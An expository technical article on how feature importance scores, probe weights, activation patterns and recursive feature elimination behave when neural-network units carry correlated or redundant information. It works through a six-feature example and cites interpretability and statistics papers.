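# Feature importance under correlated or redundant features in neural networks

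## What importance means when features share information

Feature importance measures how much each input matters to a model's predictions. Statisticians use importance scores to decide which variables to collect or keep. Researchers who study neural networks use them to find the parts of a network that hold a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. The scores become hard to interpret when several inputs carry the same information, because a single score per input cannot show both the effect of removing that input alone and the effect of removing it along with the others. For example, a model with four copies of one signal can lose any one of them without predicting worse, but its predictions get much worse if it loses all four.

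A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. A *unit* is one coordinate of this internal activity, and its *activation* is its value on a given input. A unit may be a neuron, a coordinate of a layer's output, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of latents, only a few of which are active at once). Even small networks have thousands of units. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) counted 9,984 units in BERT-base, an early language model from Google, across 13 layers of 768 coordinates each.

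Researchers may want to know which units in a neural network encode a given concept. One common criterion, stated formally in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that a unit represents a concept if its activation can sort inputs by that concept. But a network may spread a concept over many units, so researchers often train a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier that takes the activations and predicts whether the concept is present. Each unit is then a *feature*, meaning one input column of the classifier, and the concept label is the *target*. The usual next step, described in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), is to rank the units by the probe's weights. How good that ranking is depends on what the researcher wanted to rank the units by.

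### Marginal, conditional and causal importance

*Marginal importance* is how well a feature predicts the target by itself. A researcher can measure it with the feature's correlation with the target, or with the accuracy of a classifier trained on only that feature.

A feature's *conditional importance* is how much prediction worsens when the researcher removes it and refits the classifier on the remaining features. Refitting lets the classifier use those features to make up for as much of the loss as it can.

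*Causal importance* is how much the network's output changes when the researcher alters a unit, for instance by *ablation*, which sets the unit's activation to zero or another fixed value. The researcher measures it without using a probe or retraining the network.

Let v(S) be the amount of the target's variance that the best predictor explains using only the features in the set S. The marginal importance of feature j is v({j}), and its conditional importance is v(all features) − v(all features except j). *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines both this way, as reductions in prediction error.

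"Marginal" has another meaning in the literature on explaining fitted models, where marginal sampling replaces a feature's value with one drawn from its overall distribution, regardless of the other features' values. Conditional sampling draws only values that are consistent with the other features. Neither method changes the fitted model. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal sampling for explanations "true to the model" and conditional sampling for explanations "true to the data". *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the feature rankings produced by the two methods. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical order, was about 0.8 on insurance data and only about 0.5 on California house prices. Strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude moved most.

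### An example with six features

In this example, three independent signals A, B and C each have variance 1, and their covariances with a target of variance 1 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25. The target can be an ordinary yes/no concept label, since an evenly balanced label coded as +1 and −1 has variance 1. The classifier has six input columns: four exact copies of A, one column for B and one for C. It is linear and fitted by least squares, so the results can be calculated from these numbers.

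Each signal has variance 1, so the variance it explains is its squared covariance with the target. This is 0.36 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.0625 for C. The signals are independent, so these add up to 0.5825.

| Column | Covariance with the target | Variance explained alone | Variance lost on removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
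| All four copies of A together | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Each copy of A has the highest marginal importance of any column, 0.6 as a covariance or 0.36 as a reduction in error. Its conditional importance is exactly zero, because the other three copies contain the same information. The two measures therefore rank the copies of A at opposite extremes, and sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

Neither set of scores adds up to the total variance the classifier can explain. The six marginal scores sum to 1.6625, almost three times that total, because A's contribution appears in four of them. The six conditional scores sum to 0.2225. They omit the 0.36 that the copies of A explain as a group, because no single copy adds anything once the others are known.

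One way to divide the shared part is Shapley importance, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages the gain from adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. Adding a copy of A yields a gain of 0.36 if it comes before the other three copies and nothing otherwise, so each copy receives a quarter of 0.36, or 0.09, which ranks it below B and above C. With six copies, each would receive 0.06 and rank below C as well, although the signal would be just as strong.

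Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, also object to Shapley importance, because it can credit a feature that the target does not depend on. They take two features with a correlation of 0.6 and a target that depends on only one of them. The Shapley formula gives the other feature 18 percent of the total credit, by direct calculation. They consider this a false discovery and propose, as a minimum requirement, that importance be zero exactly when a feature adds nothing to the rest. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen hold that crediting a proxy is not an error, because the proxy helps whenever the original is missing. The dispute is about purpose. Scientists looking for the variables behind an outcome have good reason to want the stricter rule, but people choosing a cheap substitute measurement do not.

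### What the network uses

The table does not determine the causal importance of any column. The four copies of A have the same activation on every input, so no method that uses only activations and labels can tell them apart. But the next layer may multiply the first copy by a large weight and the other three by zero. Ablating the first copy would then change the network's output, while ablating any of the others would have no effect.

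This gap exists without redundancy too. A probe is a separate model, and as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out, the network need not use the features that the probe uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions. They trained an image network to count objects. The network holds one vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector that it uses to produce its answer. They copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the count changed. Separately, they trained linear probes to read the count from the same vectors. In the last layers, the probes recovered the count from the object patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object patches changed the answer even though the probes did poorly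 on them. These interventions exchanged whole vectors of 768 units, so they show that the information a probe can read and the information the network uses can differ, but not which single units matter most.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, in two ways. One ranking used each latent's alignment with the weights of a probe for true and false statements, and the other used how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to the latent. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though chance would give 0.61. I would not judge probes in general by this overlap, because the alignment score ignores how active a latent is. A selection that took activity into account picked out latents with markedly more effect on the answer when ablated.

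### Correlation and redundancy

A feature is *redundant* when it adds little or nothing once certain other features are available. In the six-feature example, the redundant features are also correlated, because exact copies correlate perfectly, but in general neither redundancy nor correlation implies the other.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, use small constructed cases to show that a variable correlated with another may or may not add information. Two classes have their centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and within each class the two variables vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Each variable separates the classes equally well, and their correlation over the whole dataset is 0.5. The second variable still helps, because averaging the two keeps the centres the same distance apart and shrinks the noise by a factor of √2. Guyon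 and Elisseeff then stretch the classes along the line that joins the centres until the two variables are nearly identical and the second adds almost nothing. If they stretch the classes at right angles to that line instead, the variables are strongly anti-correlated within each class, and together they separate the classes far better than either alone.

A variable that has no predictive value alone can even be useful in combination with another. Suppose one unit carries pure noise N with variance 1, and another carries N + 0.1Y, where Y is the target, independent of N and also with variance 1. The two units have a correlation of 0.995. The noise unit predicts nothing about Y, and the other explains about 1 percent of its variance. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.1Y, which determines Y exactly. A researcher who dropped either unit as a duplicate would therefore lose nearly all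 the information about Y.

A feature can be redundant even when its correlation with every other feature is low. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of 100 independent units of equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is only 0.1, so a table of pairwise correlations would not reveal the redundancy. Yet the hundred together determine it completely, so its conditional importance given them is zero for every target. Redundancy is a relation between a feature and a set of other features, and it often holds only for a particular target.

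### Why trained networks hold redundant units

Large networks have more units than their tasks require, and the extra units often carry the same information as others. Dalvi and colleagues grouped BERT's units by the correlation of their activations and kept one random unit per group. Classifiers trained on the remaining 15 percent matched the average accuracy of classifiers trained on all the units. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes one way this redundancy arises. During training, neurons in the same layer gather into groups with similar outputs. Small initial weights encourage this grouping, as does dropout, which switches off random units during training.

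In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found a looser kind of overlap in image classifiers, where any large enough subset of units in the last hidden layer can stand in for the rest, and a unit can be redundant without having a near-copy. They kept a random subset of that layer and deleted the other units without retraining. In a network with 512 units in the layer, about 100 random units were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly, and a linear map from such a subset reconstructed the whole layer with only small, independent errors. The effect appeared only when they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and continued until the training error reached zero.

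Exact duplicate neurons seem rare in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons that appear to be duplicates by their activations, but very few by their weights. One explanation it offers is that such neurons respond similarly to common features of text but differently to rare ones. If so, two neurons may be redundant for the concept a probe tests but quite distinct for another concept.

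### Matching the measure to the question

Someone building a classifier needs to know which columns to keep. One copy of A, plus B and C, explains the full 0.5825 with half the columns. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that picking the most relevant variables individually is usually a poor way to build a predictor when the variables are redundant. Here, the top three columns by marginal importance are all copies of A, and together they explain 0.36. Conditional importance measures what each column adds to the others, but it cannot safely guide the removal of several columns at once, because every copy of A scores zero and removing them all would lose the strongest signal.

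A researcher describing where a network encodes a concept should list all four copies of A, since each contains the information. Marginal importance finds all four, but it misses units that are informative only in combination, like the noise unit above. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no part in the encoding.

Anyone who plans to change the network's behaviour needs to measure causal importance, which requires intervening on the network. Redundancy complicates this measurement too, because ablating one unit may have no effect when other units perform the same function.

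Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the most severe form of the conflict by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. When some features are exact repeats, they suggest filtering them out or choosing a *representative*, a single column that stands for the group. With one column for A, its conditional importance becomes 0.36 and it ranks first on both measures. Near-copies satisfy the assumption, but the difficulty remains. If each of the four copies has independent noise of variance 0.1 added to it, removing one lowers explained variance by about 0.003 instead of zero. Removing C, the weakest of the three signals, still lowers it about twenty times as much.

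## How linear weights divide credit among correlated features

A linear probe predicts by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. When features share information, a weight measures neither marginal nor conditional importance, so researchers who rank units by weight can't safely infer that a unit with a large weight encodes the concept or that one with a small weight doesn't. In a least-squares fit, conditional importance equals the squared weight multiplied by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. A feature that nearly duplicates another can therefore have a moderate weight but almost no conditional importance.

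### The formula for squared error

Suppose that every feature and the target have mean 0 and variance 1. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights when they fit a probe, because it may have thousands of features and few examples. *Ridge* regression penalises the squared weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

average of (y − w₁x₁ − … − wₚxₚ)² + λ(w₁² + … + wₚ²),

where y is the target and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives one equation per feature:

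(sum over all features i of Cov(xⱼ, xᵢ) · wᵢ) + λwⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, y).

Now take a group of k features that have the same correlation r with each other and the same covariance c with the target, and that are uncorrelated with everything else. Their equations are identical, so they all get the same weight w. The equation for each becomes w + (k − 1)rw + λw = c, and therefore

w = c / (1 + (k − 1)r + λ).

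For exact copies, r is 1 and each weight is c / (k + λ). Adding copies increases k but leaves c unchanged, so each weight falls even though every copy predicts the target as well as before. Researchers use the term *correlation bias* for this fall in each feature's reported importance as its group grows, and they have also measured it in simulations.

In the six-feature example, with its four copies of signal A, a penalty of λ = 0.1 gives each copy a weight of 0.6/4.1 = 0.146. B gets 0.4/1.1 = 0.364 and C gets 0.25/1.1 = 0.227, so each copy of A ranks below both, even though A is the strongest signal. With only two copies, A would still rank below B, and with three it would also rank below C.

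Credit is also split among features that aren't exact copies. If the four features correlate at only 0.6 with each other, and each still has a covariance of 0.6 with the target, each gets a weight of 0.207, which is below C's. Together the four explain 0.51 of the target's variance, compared with 0.36 for the exact copies, but they still rank last by weight.

Noise in the units affects the group the same way the penalty does. If each copy of A carries independent noise of variance 0.1, its variance rises to 1.1, and ordinary least squares with no penalty again gives it a weight of 0.6/4.1 = 0.146.

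The ranking also depends on λ. Each copy of A ranks above C once λ exceeds about 1.14, and above B as well once λ exceeds 5. When the penalty is very strong, the correlations between features have little effect on the weights, and each weight becomes roughly c/λ, which is proportional to the feature's covariance with the target. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) describes ridge as shrinking the correlations between features for this reason. A penalty this strong also makes the classifier worse. At λ = 6 the weights rank A first, but the predictions explain only 0.29 of the target's variance, half of what is possible with the six columns, so a researcher who tunes λ for accuracy is unlikely to choose such a value.

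### How the penalty decides the split

Without a penalty, the data don't determine how exact copies of a feature share their weight. The prediction depends only on the sum of the four weights, which least squares fixes at 0.6. Weights of 0.15 each fit as well as 0.6 on one copy and zero on the rest, or 100 on one and −99.4 on another. The split therefore depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent gives every copy the same update at each step, so the weights stay equal if they all start at zero and keep their initial differences if they start at random values.

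Least squares gives near-copies unique weights, but the split between them can vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose two near-copies of A correlate at 0.99, B and C are present as before, and the researcher has 1,000 examples. The standard error is about 0.02 for the sum of the two weights and about 0.29 for their difference. Both weights should be close to 0.30, but an ordinary sample could give 0.45 and 0.16, ranking one copy above B and the other below C.

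The *lasso* penalises absolute weights instead of squared ones, which drives many of them to exactly zero. It shrinks the total weight of a group of copies but doesn't determine how that total is split, because a total of 0.55 adds the same penalty whether it is all on one column or spread across four. The only restriction is that the copies cannot have opposite signs, which would increase the penalty without improving the fit. With near-copies, as Zou and Hastie point out, the lasso tends to select one feature from the group, and small random variations in the data determine which one. A unit with a lasso weight of zero may therefore carry as much information about the concept as the top-ranked unit.

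Zou and Hastie designed the *elastic net* to remove this arbitrariness. It penalizes both the sum of the weights' absolute values and the sum of their squares. It still sets the weights of weak features to zero, but it gives exact copies equal weights, which they call the *grouping effect*. If two copies have different weights, replacing both with their average doesn't change the predictions, which depend only on the sum of the two weights. The averaging lowers the sum of squares (from 0.36 to 0.18 when weights of 0.6 and 0 both become 0.3) and doesn't raise the sum of absolute values, so the unequal weights could not have been the minimum.

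Zou and Hastie proved a bound on how much the weights of two nearly identical features can differ when the weights have the same sign. The bound is proportional to √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the features, and inversely proportional to the strength of the squared penalty. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bound by a factor of about three. Halving the strength of the squared penalty doubles the bound, so a weak penalty does little to guarantee similar weights.

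The averaging argument extends beyond squared error to any classifier whose training objective combines a measure of how well the predictions fit with a penalty on squared weights. A linear support vector machine minimises the squared weights plus a loss for every example that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. That loss depends on the features only through the predictions, so exact copies again get equal weights. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty also gives exact copies equal weights. For both classifiers, the values of these weights differ from those in the formula above.

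The table shows the weights for the six-feature example, with every penalty strength set to 0.1.

| | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | any split | 0.146 | any split without opposite signs | 0.134 |
| Sum over the copies of A | 0.6 | 0.585 | 0.55 | 0.537 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.364 | 0.35 | 0.318 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.2 | 0.182 |

The elastic net makes the ranking of the copies reproducible, but each copy of A still ranks last.

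### Adding the weights back together

One repair is to add the weights of the copies together, as in the row of sums. Under ridge, the four copies of A have a total weight of 0.585, which puts the signal back in first place. A single column for A would have had a weight of 0.545. The total for four is slightly higher because a total weight W adds λW² to the penalty when it sits on one column, but only λW²/4 when four columns share it equally.

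The sum of several features' weights fairly measures their joint contribution when the features carry the same signal with the same sign and scale. A researcher can easily correct for differences in scale by standardising the features first or multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. When features are only partly correlated, the sum overstates their joint contribution. The weights of the four features with correlations of 0.6 add up to 0.83, but the standard deviation of their joint contribution to the prediction is only 0.69.

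Summing a group's weights can also mislead when their signs differ. Suppose two of the four copies of A are mirror images, active when the others are inactive. Their weights are then −0.146, and the four weights sum to zero, although the group contributes exactly what it did before. Summing absolute values fixes this case but overstates the contribution when large weights cancel. The unpenalised weights of 100 and −99.4 have absolute values that sum to 199.4, but their joint contribution is only 0.6 times A. A safer measure is the standard deviation of the group's weighted sum of activations, which is 0.585 for the ridge fit, mirrored or not. To use it, the researcher still has to know which units belong to the group.

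### Large weights on features that carry no information

Opposite signs can also mean that the classifier is using one feature to remove noise from another, as it would with the units N and N + 0.1Y described earlier. A version with a stronger signal has units x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where the concept's signal s and the noise n are independent and each have variance 1. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two units therefore rank equally by absolute weight, even though x₂ alone carries no information about the concept.

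x₂ is a *suppressor*, a feature that has no association with the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that definitions of suppressors in the literature partly contradict each other. Unlike the copies, x₂ has zero marginal importance, and removing it would lower the explained variance from 1 to 0.5, because s + n alone predicts only half the variance of s.

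In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example in which a linear classifier puts more weight on an uninformative channel than on an informative one. Two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel separates them, and noise correlates the channels negatively. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should have been removed.

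Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example with s and n, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, which gives

- for x₁: 2 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 1
- for x₂: 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0.

The result (1, 0) is the *activation pattern*. Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the classifier's output. A researcher can use the weights to combine the features and extract the signal, and the pattern to see which features contain it.

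The derivation assumes that each feature, measured from its mean, equals its pattern entry times the classifier's output, plus noise uncorrelated with that output. Haufe and colleagues proved that the pattern is unique under this assumption. For a single output, it equals the covariance matrix of the features times the weights, divided by the variance of the output. (With several outputs, the inverse of their covariance matrix replaces the division, so no output may be an exact linear combination of the others.) The pattern describes the classifier's actual output, so if the classifier extracts the signal badly, the noise left in the output affects the pattern too.

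Patterns also undo the division of credit among copies. Each of the four copies of A has a covariance of 1 with itself and with the other three, so its entry is four times 0.146, or 0.585. The entries for B and C remain 0.364 and 0.227, so the copies of A tie for first, and no one has to identify them as a group.

This works because the pattern is very close to marginal importance. The ridge equations imply that the entry for feature j, before dividing by the output's variance, is Cov(xⱼ, y) − λwⱼ. With no penalty, this is exactly the covariance between the feature and the target, which a researcher could have calculated without fitting a probe. Haufe and colleagues accept that although least-squares classification predicts better than analyzing one feature at a time, its pattern adds nothing to the interpretation. The equivalence is only approximate with a ridge penalty or with another loss,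 such as logistic loss. In the s and n example with λ = 0.1, the suppressor's entry is 0.076 and the informative unit's is 0.916.

Patterns therefore share the limits of marginal importance. They can give equal scores to a unit the classifier needs and a unit it could replace without losing accuracy. If two concepts tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight units that encode the other. Haufe and colleagues consider this tolerable because those units are statistically related to the concept, whereas raw weights can also highlight units that are not.

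They tested the idea on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid, where they knew which channels carried the signal. A strong distractor overlapped with the signal in one corner of the grid and appeared alone in another. They fitted logistic regression to 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each and compared its weights with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with ridge. It was 0.96 to 0.99 for both the recovered patterns and the plain covariance of each channel with the label. All the weight vectors had large values in the corner with only the distractor, and these values recurred from dataset to dataset, so a consistent ranking can still be wrong about which channels carry the signal.

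Penalties help a classifier extract the signal from limited data, but they do not make its weights show which features contain that signal. For example, a sparse set of weights can extract a signal that appears in many channels. Whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated before fitting, does not solve this problem in general either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) derives the best classifier for features whitened using an eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix. It finds that the suppressor, which contains no signal but helps cancel noise in other features, still has a nonzero weight.

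The distinction between weights and patterns also applies to directions in a neural network's activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) examines concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to separate activations with a concept from activations without it. In simulations with two units and a known concept direction, the pattern recovered that direction, but the classifier's weights diverged from it because they adapted to the distractor. Weight-based directions also changed with the penalty strength and the random seed, particularly when data were scarce.

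More elaborate importance scores often have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a range of methods on a two-feature problem of this kind. Permutation importance, which measures the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values, gave the suppressor a score above zero. So did several popular methods for explaining individual predictions, including LIME and SHAP. The activation pattern gave exactly zero, as did a measure of how much the expected output varies with one feature. Wilming and colleagues attribute these zero scores to the use of the data's correlation structure, but that cannot be sufficient, because by their own formulas a version of SHAP that also uses the correlations still gives the suppressor credit. Their analysis covers one linear problem without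 interactions, and they expect suppressors in real data to carry at least a little information about the target.

Researchers disagree about whether a large weight on a suppressor is an error. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that people take a high importance score to mean that a feature is associated with the target, so a method should give no importance to features without that association. For example, suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the expected rise, and a high score for age would mislead a doctor about the disease. On the other side, *cc-Shapley* argues that scores for single features are not enough, because they miss information that variables carry only in combination.

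A researcher asking which units encode a concept has better reason to use patterns than weights, unless the concept appears only in combinations of units. Weights are still the right choice for explaining how the probe makes its prediction. How often suppressors distort rankings in practice is an open question. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the size of the effect is hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

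### Linguistic correlation analysis

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) is an early and influential example of using probe weights to rank neurons. The researchers studied recurrent networks trained either to translate between languages or to predict the next word. These networks process a sentence word by word, and transformers have since largely replaced them in language modelling. The researchers called their method *linguistic correlation analysis*, though it ranks neurons by classifier weights, not correlations.

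An automatic tagger first labels every word in a set of sentences, for instance as a noun or a verb. The researchers run the sentences through the network and record each neuron's activation at each word. They then train a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty to predict the label from these activations. To find the neurons for one label, they sort that label's weights by absolute value.

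To rank neurons across the whole set of labels, the researchers first collect, for each label, the top neurons that together account for a small percentage of its total absolute weight. They put these neurons at the top of the list, then raise the percentage slightly and append any new neurons, repeating this until they reach 100 percent. A neuron with a large weight for one rare label can therefore rank above a neuron with middling weights for many labels.

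Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected networks to contain both single neurons devoted to a property and groups of neurons that share one. The lasso part singles out the devoted neurons, and the ridge part helps keep a whole correlated group instead of one arbitrary member. The members still divide the credit, so a large group can rank low. After a search over strengths, Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to a very weak 0.00001, which gave an accuracy of 93.4 percent on English parts of speech, compared with 94.0 percent without any penalty. Zou and Hastie's bound applies to squared error and not to logistic regression, but it suggests that such a small ridge penalty may do little to equalise the weights of neurons that are only approximately copies.

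The researchers tested the ranking in two ways. First, they kept the top or bottom 10 percent of neurons and set the rest to zero in the test data, without retraining the classifier. Second, they trained a new classifier on only the neurons they had kept. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for some of the part-of-speech tests.

| Network and language | All neurons | Top 10%, not retrained | Bottom 10%, not retrained | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
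|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, French | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| Next-word prediction, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Next-word prediction, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

Without retraining, the bottom neurons look almost useless. This result is almost guaranteed, because the test removes the neurons with large weights from a classifier that depends on them. After retraining, the bottom tenth of the neurons in the English translation network reached 80.6 percent accuracy, only 8.5 points behind the top tenth, and the bottom fifth reached 87.2 percent. The small weights of these neurons reflected how little they added to the others, and were a poor guide to how much information about parts of speech they held.

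The ranking was still informative, since the top neurons did better in every comparison. On average, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 12.8 points in the translation networks and by 25.5 points in the next-word networks. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across the neurons but unevenly. They suspected that it is spread more widely in the translation networks, but noted that a difference in architecture could also explain the gap.

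The recovery shows that the low-ranked neurons as a group overlap heavily with the rest in the label information they carry, but not that any of them is a copy of a high-ranked neuron. Two hundred neurons that each carry a small, distinct piece of information about the label could together reach the same accuracy. High accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is using grammatical information. Assigning each English word its most frequent tag already gave 91.6 percent accuracy, so a classifier could score well using neurons that only help to identify the word.

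The same ambiguity affects one of the study's better-known findings. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many neurons made up a quarter of a label's total weight. Nouns and verbs needed several dozen, while the end-of-sentence marker needed fewer than ten, so they described nouns and verbs as distributed and the marker as focused. But if the ridge penalty divides weight evenly among copies, a property that one neuron encodes and thirty others repeat will also need many neurons to reach a quarter of the weight. A high count therefore doesn't show whether the network assembles a property from many different pieces or stores it many times.

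The researchers also removed neurons from the translation network itself, in the order of the probe-weight ranking. They compared the results with those from another of their methods, which used no labels and favoured neurons with close counterparts in separately trained networks. Removing neurons by probe weight harmed translation more than removing the neurons the other method ranked last, but less than removing those it ranked first. Later studies have compared the probe-weight ranking with simpler alternatives.

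## What recursive elimination does to correlated features

The low-ranked neurons in Dalvi and colleagues' translation network looked almost useless until the researchers trained a new classifier on them alone. *Recursive feature elimination* (RFE) includes this kind of retraining in the ranking itself: it trains a classifier, removes the features with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats. When RFE removes one copy of a signal, retraining shifts its weight to the remaining copies, so a strong signal that many units share can move back up the ranking. RFE is therefore good at finding a small set of features that predicts well, but much worse at finding every unit that carries a concept, because it discards most duplicates and scatters the rest through the ranking.

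### The algorithm

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, introduced RFE to find genes that distinguish types of tissue. They had measurements of several thousand genes from a few dozen patients, so they faced the same shortage of examples that researchers often face with probes. Their version, SVM-RFE, uses a linear support vector machine:

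1. Standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Train the classifier on the surviving features.
3. Square each feature's weight.
4. Remove the feature with the smallest square and place it at the front of the ranked list.
5. Return to step 2 until no features remain.

The last feature to go ends up at the top of the list.

Ranking features by squared weight is meant to reflect how much the training loss would rise if a feature's weight were set to zero. The slope of the loss is zero at the minimum, so to second order the rise is half the second derivative of the loss times the squared weight. With squared error and standardised features, the second derivative is the same for every feature, so the squared weights alone determine the order. A linear support vector machine minimises half the sum of squared weights, subject to constraints, and the same reasoning gives half the squared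 weight.

This argument depends on keeping the other weights fixed. Suppose least squares gives each of the four copies of A in the six-feature example a weight of 0.15. Setting one of them to zero raises the error by 0.15², or 0.0225, but refitting the other three removes this increase.

Guyon and colleagues retrain after each removal because the criterion estimates the effect of removing one feature and becomes unreliable when several are removed at once. They point out that retraining makes no difference to methods that score each feature separately, since those scores do not depend on which other features are present.

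### The six-feature example, round by round

The table shows each round of the elimination, which uses a ridge penalty of 0.1 and removes one feature per round. The last column gives the variance that the best linear predictor could explain with the features left after that round.

| Round | Weight of each copy of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Column removed | Variance explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
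| 1 | 0.146 (four copies) | 0.364 | 0.227 | A | 0.5825 |
| 2 | 0.194 (three copies) | 0.364 | 0.227 | A | 0.5825 |
| 3 | 0.286 (two copies) | 0.364 | 0.227 | C | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.286 (two copies) | 0.364 | – | A | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.545 (one copy) | 0.364 | – | B | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.545 (one copy) | – | – | A | 0 |

The final order, from best to worst, is A, B, A, C, A, A. Signal A now comes first, as it should, but its four copies rank first, third, fifth and sixth even though they are identical. In real data, where the copies are never quite exact, sampling noise would decide which copy ranked first and which ranked last.

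RFE also mistakenly drops C in the third round while keeping two copies of A, one of which is redundant. The next table compares how much variance the top-ranked columns explain when columns are ranked by RFE, by the weights from a single fit, and by covariance with the target.

| Columns kept | RFE | Weights from one fit | Covariance with the target | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
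| 2 | 0.52 | 0.2225 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.5825 | 0.36 | 0.5825 |
| 4 | 0.5825 | 0.5825 | 0.36 | 0.5825 |
| 5 | 0.5825 | 0.5825 | 0.52 | 0.5825 |

RFE does far better than the single fit when only one or two columns remain. At three columns it does worse, because the single fit happens to rank B, C and one copy of A at the top. A criterion that accounted for refitting would remove the three spare copies first and give the best possible result at every size. For least squares, this criterion needs no extra training, because the formula for conditional importance uses only the fitted weights and the features' covariances. The lasso can produce the same order by chance if it puts all of A's weight on one copy, because the other three then have zero weight and are removed first.

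Guyon and colleagues give an example in which retraining preserves a signal that a single fit would lose. Two equally useful features appear twice and three times, as x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂, x₂. A single fit divides each signal's weight equally among its copies, giving ¼ to each x₁ and ⅙ to each x₂, so selecting the top two columns keeps both copies of x₁ and drops x₂ entirely. RFE removes one x₂ and retrains, which gives each of the four remaining columns a weight of ¼. It ends with one copy of each feature. They note that the ties allow several final orders, and that in their real data a slight change in the feature set often produced a completely different ranking.

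### Removing many features at once

Removing one feature per round is slow, so researchers often remove several at once. This can undo the benefit of retraining. If the first round in the six-feature example removes the four lowest-ranked columns, it deletes every copy of A. Explained variance drops from 0.5825 to 0.2225, and later rounds can't recover the loss because RFE never puts a feature back.

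The number of columns removed at once affects which ones remain. Removing three would leave A, B and C, the best possible set of three. For the leukaemia data, Guyon and colleagues cut the number of genes to a power of two and then halved it repeatedly. On the six columns, this schedule would keep four, then two, then one, and each of those sets would be the best of its size.

Halving is riskier when a large group of copies is mixed with many uninformative units. Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 examples and 402 units, of which 100 are copies of A, 300 contain only noise, and the other two are B and C. Each copy gets a weight of 0.6/100.1, or about 0.006. The noise units get weights of around ±0.02 by chance, so most of them outrank every copy of A. The first halving removes the 201 lowest-ranked units, including all 100 copies. If units were removed one at a time, the remaining copies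 would gain weight as others were removed, and the last one would reach 0.545.

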